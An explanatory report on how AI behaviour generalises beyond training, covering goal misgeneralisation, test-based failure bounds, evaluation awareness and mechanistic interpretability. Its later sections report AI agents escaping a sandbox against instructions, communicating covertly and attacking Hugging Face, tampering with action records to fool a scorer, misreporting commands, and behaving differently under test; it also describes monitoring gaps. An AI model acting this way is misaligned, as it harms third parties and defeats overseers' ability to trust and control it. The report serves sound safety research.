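# Predicting how AI systems behave outside their training conditions: interpretability and the science of deep learning

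## Why behaviour in training does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but they do not write the behaviour itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that they cannot fully predict or control it. This matters most when a system meets conditions that its training did not contain, because networks that performed equally well in training can behave differently in those conditions.

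Two fields of research are relevant to this problem. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, especially its mechanisms, which are the parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour. The science of deep learning is the study of training and why it produces one network rather than another. The question for both is whether they let anyone predict what a system will do.

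### How training produces behaviour

A network takes an input $x$, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the parameters are organised in a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that turns negative values into zero. The units of a layer are called neurons, and the numbers they compute for a particular input are called activations. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

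Training starts from random parameters. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples fall short of the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction, and $\eta$ controls how far. The only data in this formula are the training examples, so the network's behaviour on inputs unlike any of them is a by-product of training.

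A language model usually goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule (often derived from human preferences) gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that most such methods work by reshaping the data on which the model in effect trains, and so affect its internal structure only indirectly.

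### What can change after training

Developers usually test a trained network on examples held back from training. Inputs from the same source as the training or test data are in distribution, and inputs that differ systematically from that data are out of distribution (OOD). A model's generalisation rule is the rule it actually follows on inputs it was not trained on. A prediction about that rule may need to hold for new inputs, in a new deployment setting, or for a more capable system. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports experiments that illustrate all of these.

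The mildest departure from training conditions is a change in the inputs. Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. Each dialogue involved an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But it asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values.

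A new deployment setting changes a system's circumstances. In a small grid-world game, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, then let it run for 200 steps. In these longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Nobody had altered the game, but the agent had run for longer than in training and its own success had changed its surroundings.

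A prediction can also fail when a system becomes more capable. Another agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both meant chopping more. Once it became competent, it cut down every tree in most of its environments, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. This is a toy example in which skill improved within a single run, and moving from one language model to its successor changes far more at once.

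### The CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin, getting past monsters and obstacles on the way. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route doesn't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

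The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

To see why training did not prevent this, let $R$ be the reward the designers had in mind, given for touching the coin, and let $R'$ be a reward of the same size given for reaching the right-hand end. The two events coincide in the training levels, so $R = R'$ throughout, as Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) state for their replication in *CoinRun*. Every policy (way of choosing actions) therefore receives exactly the same reward under both. The updates are also identical, so a designer who wanted an agent that goes right, and rewarded that, would have ended up with an agent with the same parameters, given the same random seed. A training score, however high, could therefore give no information about which of the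 two goals the agent had learned.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to promote their company's remedy, but their figures for the ordinary agent are useful. It collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%, so most of the coins lay in the agent's path. In one level the agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.63-point difference to the agent's skill with monsters and obstacles, which is plausible. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would, so a weak tendency to seek the coin is hard to rule out.

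Even "ran to the end" is consistent with more than one rule. The agent's network has two outputs: an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone inspecting the critic would have predicted that the agent stops at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor was following the rule "move right" rather than the rule "go to the end wall" that the critic's estimates suggested.

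Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. One of Shah and colleagues' agents displayed both. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. It got stuck when its view was flipped upside down, which was a capability failure. When it was given a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, it followed smoothly and did far worse than random movement would have, even though it could observe the penalties it was incurring. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and neither group claims that the network contains a representation of a goal.

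The CoinRun agent learned "move right" because of inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favour one of several rules that fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes for the intended goal that rely on simpler features or bring reward more often. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designer meant by the line, which the training mazes don't determine.

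### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the general condition. Let $P$ be the source of the training and test data, and let the risk of a predictor $f$ be its expected loss on fresh examples from that source:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

A pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of predictors that the pipeline could return and whose risk is equally close to the best achievable. The pipeline is underspecified when $\mathcal{F}^*$ has many distinct members, meaning that several generalisation rules fit the data equally well. Every member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ does equally well on test data from the training distribution $P$, so an in-distribution test does not show how the returned predictor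 will behave on data from anywhere else.

Their example from epidemiology uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average duration of infection $D$, and early on, cases grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts, however precise, determine only that difference. If growth is 0.1 per day, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ days fits the counts, and so does $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ days. But the first epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population, and the second about 58%.

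Neural networks that perform alike in training can behave differently elsewhere just because their random seeds differed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their scores varied far more on stress tests, which deliberately depart from the training source. In CoinRun, however, different seeds gave the same misdirected behaviour. A theory of training might identify the learned rule beforehand if inductive bias pushes every run towards it, but if the rule depends on chance, someone has to examine the individual network.

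### Honesty and refusal as generalisation rules

The generality of a learned behaviour is the range of situations in which one rule keeps producing it. A model trained to request values for two unknowns and then answer could have learned a narrow habit tied to how the examples look, or a rule that applies everywhere, such as "find out what is missing". Its behaviour on those examples would be the same either way.

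Suppose developers reward a model for truthful answers to questions that human evaluators can check. The model could earn that reward by reporting what its own information supports or by saying what an evaluator would accept. These two rules diverge on questions that no evaluator can check, where honesty would matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators without making their answers correct more often. The report classes this as a misspecified goal because the feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right and the agent still pursued the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for cases where the reward is right. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different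 one, training may return an agent that optimises the different one on new distributions. The lemma shows that this is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

The same problem arises with refusal. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that nearly all its fine-tuning questions were innocuous, so that "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" fitted the training data equally well. They are not sure, because the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one. Later training can also weaken a refusal that did hold. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on benign data was enough to compromise a model's safety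 training.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical worst case in which one system does its task as intended and another pursues some other goal, but knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. By assumption, both behave identically throughout training.

More varied training data can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a major war, stay fixed throughout any training run, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

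These demonstrations also don't show how often such failures happen, because researchers designed many of them to fail. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It trained agents with over 100 different pipelines, evaluated each in over 250 out-of-distribution environments, and tried to predict the behaviour from the pipeline, reporting a good fit. This evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents, and it is much harder to say whether anything similar is possible for large language models.

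### Explaining, predicting, bounding, guaranteeing

Explaining what produced a network's behaviour, usually afterwards, is different from being able to predict it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that many popular explanation methods only do the first. In their example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. A method that highlights the influential part of the picture would pick out the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed the weakness. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to predict.

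To predict a behaviour is to say what a system will do in a given case before observing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes part of understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs". But prediction does not always need an explanation. Anyone who has watched the CoinRun agent run past a hundred coins can guess that it will run past the next one, without knowing why.

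Bounding the probability of a behaviour means showing that it occurs no more often than a stated rate, for example that the agent misses the coin in at most one in a thousand levels from a given generator. A large enough random sample of levels can support such a claim, but only for that generator. Guaranteeing that a behaviour never occurs is harder, because the claim must hold for every input in a stated class, and testing them all is rarely feasible. For example, there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible 28-by-28-pixel images in which each pixel is black or white. In this report, "guarantee" means any bound on behaviour that holds under stated assumptions, either for every input or with a stated probability.

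Researchers disagree about which of these aims is within reach, and how to get there. Some hold that broad and adversarial testing is the best available evidence of what a system will do. Those who reverse-engineer trained networks expect to use a detailed account of the mechanisms to predict behaviour in cases that no test has covered. A more pragmatic group examines a network's internals only where that answers a practical question better than a simpler method would. Others want a theory of how training builds structure, and many of them start from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning selects among solutions. Another approach is to predict a language model's behaviour from the character and motives it has learned. A leading piece of evidence for this approach is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow domain makes it misbehave broadly.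 Proponents of the most demanding programme hope to derive mathematical guarantees from explanations of the network.

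## The case for relying on tests

Developers could respond to the problem of generalisation without looking inside the network. They could test a system as broadly as possible, release it to a few users, monitor what it does, and fix the failures that turn up before giving more people access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends a cycle of this kind while conceding that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The approach can therefore work only if the failures that tests miss are small enough to survive and visible enough to fix. Many who favour it also think that a deep understanding of the network is unnecessary, or that nobody will ever have one.

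### Doubts about understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that trying to reverse-engineer large networks from their neurons and circuits will probably fail. These networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections, and scientists rarely study such systems by starting with their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People struggle to explain even their own choices, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

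Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large for a person to grasp in full. The parameters of such a model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or about a billionth of that size. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far simpler. A summary also tends to leave out edge cases, where they expect many of the risks to arise.

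This counts more against a complete explanation of a network than against an explanation of one behaviour. "Move right" is a short and fairly accurate account of what the CoinRun agent did when the coin was moved, and knowing it beforehand would have been useful. Edge cases are just as much a problem for someone who relies on tests, since a test set is a small sample of what can happen.

The argument from interpretability's track record is harder to rebut. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper in which these maps barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values, so the maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried another dataset,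 where it responded to different kinds. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for a single task, and those components did worse after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent". That is a harsh reading of the Chinchilla study, which did find part of a mechanism, but both the BERT and Chinchilla explanations held up poorly once the inputs changed.

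Hendrycks and Hiscott do not conclude that tests are enough. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust them to change what the model does.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe but reject the more positive argument, which they call "empiricism is enough". The argument is that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how a network's internal structure relates to generalisation, so the empirical methods that made today's models reasonably well behaved might keep working on later ones.

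Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of steam engines. Engineers first built these by tinkering, and only later pushed them to extreme pressures and temperatures. Fatal accidents followed, the British and French governments investigated, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to run the engines safely. The researchers expect advanced AI to push the world into similarly unfamiliar conditions.

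The analogy is a good one, but it weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument less than it may seem to. Classical thermodynamics describes heat, pressure and temperature without following individual molecules, so it is the kind of higher-level theory they recommend for complex systems. A defender of testing could also reply that developers can raise the pressure slowly and test at every step. How well this works depends on how much a test under one set of conditions reveals about the next. Simple mathematics covers the easiest case, in which the conditions do not change at all.

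### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the bound is

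$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean trials, equal to three days of actual use.

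The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred scenarios provide much less evidence than ten thousand separate scenarios, because a system that handles one wording will probably handle the others.

The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble use. The bound applies only to the source the trials came from. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a case in which the tests were misleading. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for this task contained accidental patterns that let models answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. More trials from the same datasets would have tightened the bound without exposing the shortcut.

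Lee and colleagues add that researchers often find such flaws by chance or intuition, and they hope interpretability could make the search more systematic. But they admit that many current interpretations do not meet the scientific standards this would require. In the meantime, researchers dealt with the shortcuts partly by collecting harder examples and filtering out easy ones, as a defender of testing would have recommended.

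### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The $3/n$ bound uses only the number of failures, but a developer can learn more from the same queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how a model will behave over far more queries than anyone has tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A language model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may still comply one time in a hundred. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Two queries that both ended in refusal can have very different elicitation probabilities.

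Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest values, so the method forecasts how high those values will go as the number of queries grows. It first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$, on a scale that makes the next step possible. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, this assumption makes its logarithm approximately a straight line for high scores:

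$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Reversing the conversion, $p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred scores above −2.0 and one in a thousand above −1.5, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries has added 0.5 to the score, so the line predicts −1.0 for the worst of 10,000 queries and −0.5 for the worst of 100,000, or probabilities of about 7% and 19%. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries in deployment will work about a fifth of the time, even though no query in the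 test came close to working reliably.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

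Those forecasts are still rough, with an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, although many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors stayed below 0.02. The results were better in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any wording containing a telltale term. In that experiment, the average absolute error was 0.17, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

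They also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job) and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14, only a little better than the simpler method's 0.18, on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. Those are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

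The method doesn't require an explanation of the network, so it is one of the best results for the view that tests suffice. But it assumes that the queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. Real attackers adapt to the model's answers, unlike those in these experiments, and users find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers hope that records of past use or small trial releases will supply representative queries, and they leave changes in the distribution to later work. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test but still had far fewer queries than the billions that a popular model handles.

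A rising tail gives warning only if the tested queries already elicit the behaviour with some small probability. If a model's generalisation rule includes a condition that no test query meets, such as "when nobody is checking", the scores may not rise.

### Models that distinguish tests from use

Language models may behave differently when they are being tested, because a test scenario often contains clues that it is artificial, and a model can respond to those clues as it does to anything else in its input. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually detect it in the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting.

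In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that training models to avoid covert misbehaviour had greatly reduced it in tests. The training also led the models to mention more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself lowered the rate of misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

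The effect on the $3/n$ bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining $(1-r)n$ trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests as tests, the clean record provides only as much evidence as 1,000 trials, and the maximum number of daily failures consistent with it rises from 30,000 to 300,000. The developer does not know $r$ either, because a model can respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning the clue in its reasoning.

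More recent evidence suggests that recognising a test can make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which models reason explicitly about how their training or evaluation works in order to score higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found some metagaming in the same incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that at least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Where their reasoning gave a motive, it was to deceive an automated scorer. These agents knew they were being evaluated, and this made their behaviour worse. The 20% figure should not be taken as a rate for models in general, because it comes from agents that had already found an unauthorised way to communicate.

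### Unexpected behaviour at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI reported two episodes in 2026 that bear on how well tests predict behaviour. In one, a model designed to work alone for very long periods did things during limited internal use that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. For example, it was told to post some results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then made the public submission. Earlier models had stopped when they met such a barrier. OpenAI suggests that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss this kind of failure.

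The other episode was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, in which agents had to exploit specified flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how the evaluation scored them. Many already had the correct answers, obtained illegitimately, but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

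Several signs pointed to this beforehand, which weakens the critics' case against testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who led the response did not know about the board or what it implied. They fixed some of the flaws, erased the board as a side effect, and let the evaluations resume. Within days the agents had built another board. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although several researchers told it that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. According to The Decoder, an earlier METR report had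 documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

So OpenAI had relevant observations but did not draw the right prediction from them. A defender of testing can fairly call this a failure of organisation that better reporting would fix, but someone still had to judge how the behaviour would generalise, and see that an agent leaving a note in a shared system in May might lead to hundreds of agents attacking another company in July. OpenAI now believes that the unauthorised communication began as generalisation from training in which it had allowed agents to work together. It later improved its monitor using what the investigation had taught it to look for, and searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It found that unauthorised communication and probing of its infrastructure had both increased as training went on.

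### Realistic tests and continuous monitoring

Defenders of testing can answer most of these problems with better tests. Evaluators can copy the tools, files and untidy requests of real work if models recognise artificial scenarios, and they can lengthen tests that are too short. After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. Training it to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer, and OpenAI did this without a detailed account of the network's mechanisms.

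Monitoring also addresses the $3/n$ problem. A system used 100 million times a day provides 100 million trials a day, all drawn from real use, if someone is watching for failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a running measure of how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, because the sequence can look unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, though the company was testing its own fix on failures it already knew about.

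The drawback is that the failures in these trials are real. That may be acceptable when a company can correct or compensate for its mistakes, but much less so when one failure could do great harm. In those cases, monitoring has to work quickly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

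Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, agents had made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples it found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

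## The case for reverse-engineering the trained network

Testing and monitoring don't use the evidence in the trained network itself. Any rule a model follows, including one that applies only under certain conditions, such as when nobody is checking, must be present in its parameters in some form, because the parameters and the input together determine what the network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such rules by reverse-engineering the network.

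### From mechanism to behaviour

Chris Olah, an early leader of this work who now heads interpretability research at Anthropic, described reverse-engineering a network as "similar to how one might reverse engineer a compiled binary computer program" in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). A compiled program is a file of machine instructions that almost nobody can read. An engineer who recovers readable code from it might find an instruction to delete a user's files on 1 January, and could then predict the deletion before it happens.

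Running a network shows what it does with one particular input. An account of the mechanism is more useful because it covers whole classes of inputs, including inputs that nobody would think to run. This is why Sharkey and colleagues want such an account to cover arbitrary inputs, and expect progress in the field to give greater assurance about how AI systems behave.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more practical goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). By 2027, he wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", and he described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of the models. Detecting most problems is a weaker aim than predicting everything a model will do, but it still requires researchers to recognise problems they haven't seen the model display. Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something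 Grown* describes a possible future in which engineers turn down the parts of a model that produce deception and supervise it in use with something close to a brain scan.

Researchers have advantages that neuroscientists lack. They can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and repeat the experiment on any input. They also know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs. But they lack an account of why that arithmetic produces a particular behaviour, and Hyperdimensional quotes Olah himself as saying that much of it may turn out to be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

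### Addition modulo 113

The standard demonstration that a trained network can be fully explained is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), though its network was very small even by 2023 standards. The researchers trained a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 60 + 70 = 130 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and held back the rest.

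Networks trained on such tasks often learn to answer every training pair correctly early on but fail on other pairs until much later in training, when their accuracy on those pairs rises quickly. Researchers call this grokking. It is a case of underspecification within a single training run, since a memorised table of answers and a general method of addition fit the training pairs equally well.

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network works like a set of clocks. The network represents each number $n$ by the values $\cos(w_k n)$ and $\sin(w_k n)$, which give the position of a clock hand, with

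$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The frequency $k$ sets how far the hand turns when $n$ goes up by one. The network that the researchers studied most closely used five frequencies after training: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. The hand for 60 then points to 156.1 degrees and the hand for 70 to 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so 398.2 degrees is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, which is where the hand points for 17, the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113.

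The network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so it relies on a trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $(-0.914)(-0.468) - (0.405)(-0.884) = 0.786$, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine. The attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. The last step then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

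$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would not reliably separate it from wrong answers. At frequency 14, for example, eight steps turn the hand by 112/113 of a circle, so 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 17. But 25 scores lower at the other frequencies, so adding up the scores separates the two. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but with equal weights the scores are as follows.

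| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's output, the loss rose by only about 3% and accuracy did not change. They then kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that the clock method uses. This would have hurt performance if the explanation had left out something important, but the loss fell by roughly three-quarters, which suggests that the discarded activity was mostly noise.

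Knowing the mechanism also let them study how it had formed, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the network's output, so it measures how well the clock method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, so it measures how well the network can do from memory.

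During about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training answers. Between then and pass 9,400, it came to depend on the clock method, which made restricted loss fall and excluded loss rise. Its loss on the held-back pairs hardly improved during this period, so an observer who couldn't see inside the network would have missed the change. That loss dropped only afterwards, when weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

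So a general rule developed inside the network for thousands of passes before ordinary tests detected it. The researchers did not quite forecast this, because both measures depend on the five frequencies, which they read off the finished network. A different random seed leads to different frequencies. The method also does not carry over to every network that learns the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to the architecture could produce another algorithm. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs in a moment, so nobody needed the mechanism to find out how this network behaves. The result matters mainly because it showed that gradient descent can produce a precise algorithm that no one designed, and that people can recover it.

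### Superposition

Larger networks were harder to interpret from the start. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They found neurons that detect curves or dog heads, and circuits that combine simpler detectors into more complex ones. They also found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best known responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make prediction difficult because knowing that one is active does not show which of its meanings applies.

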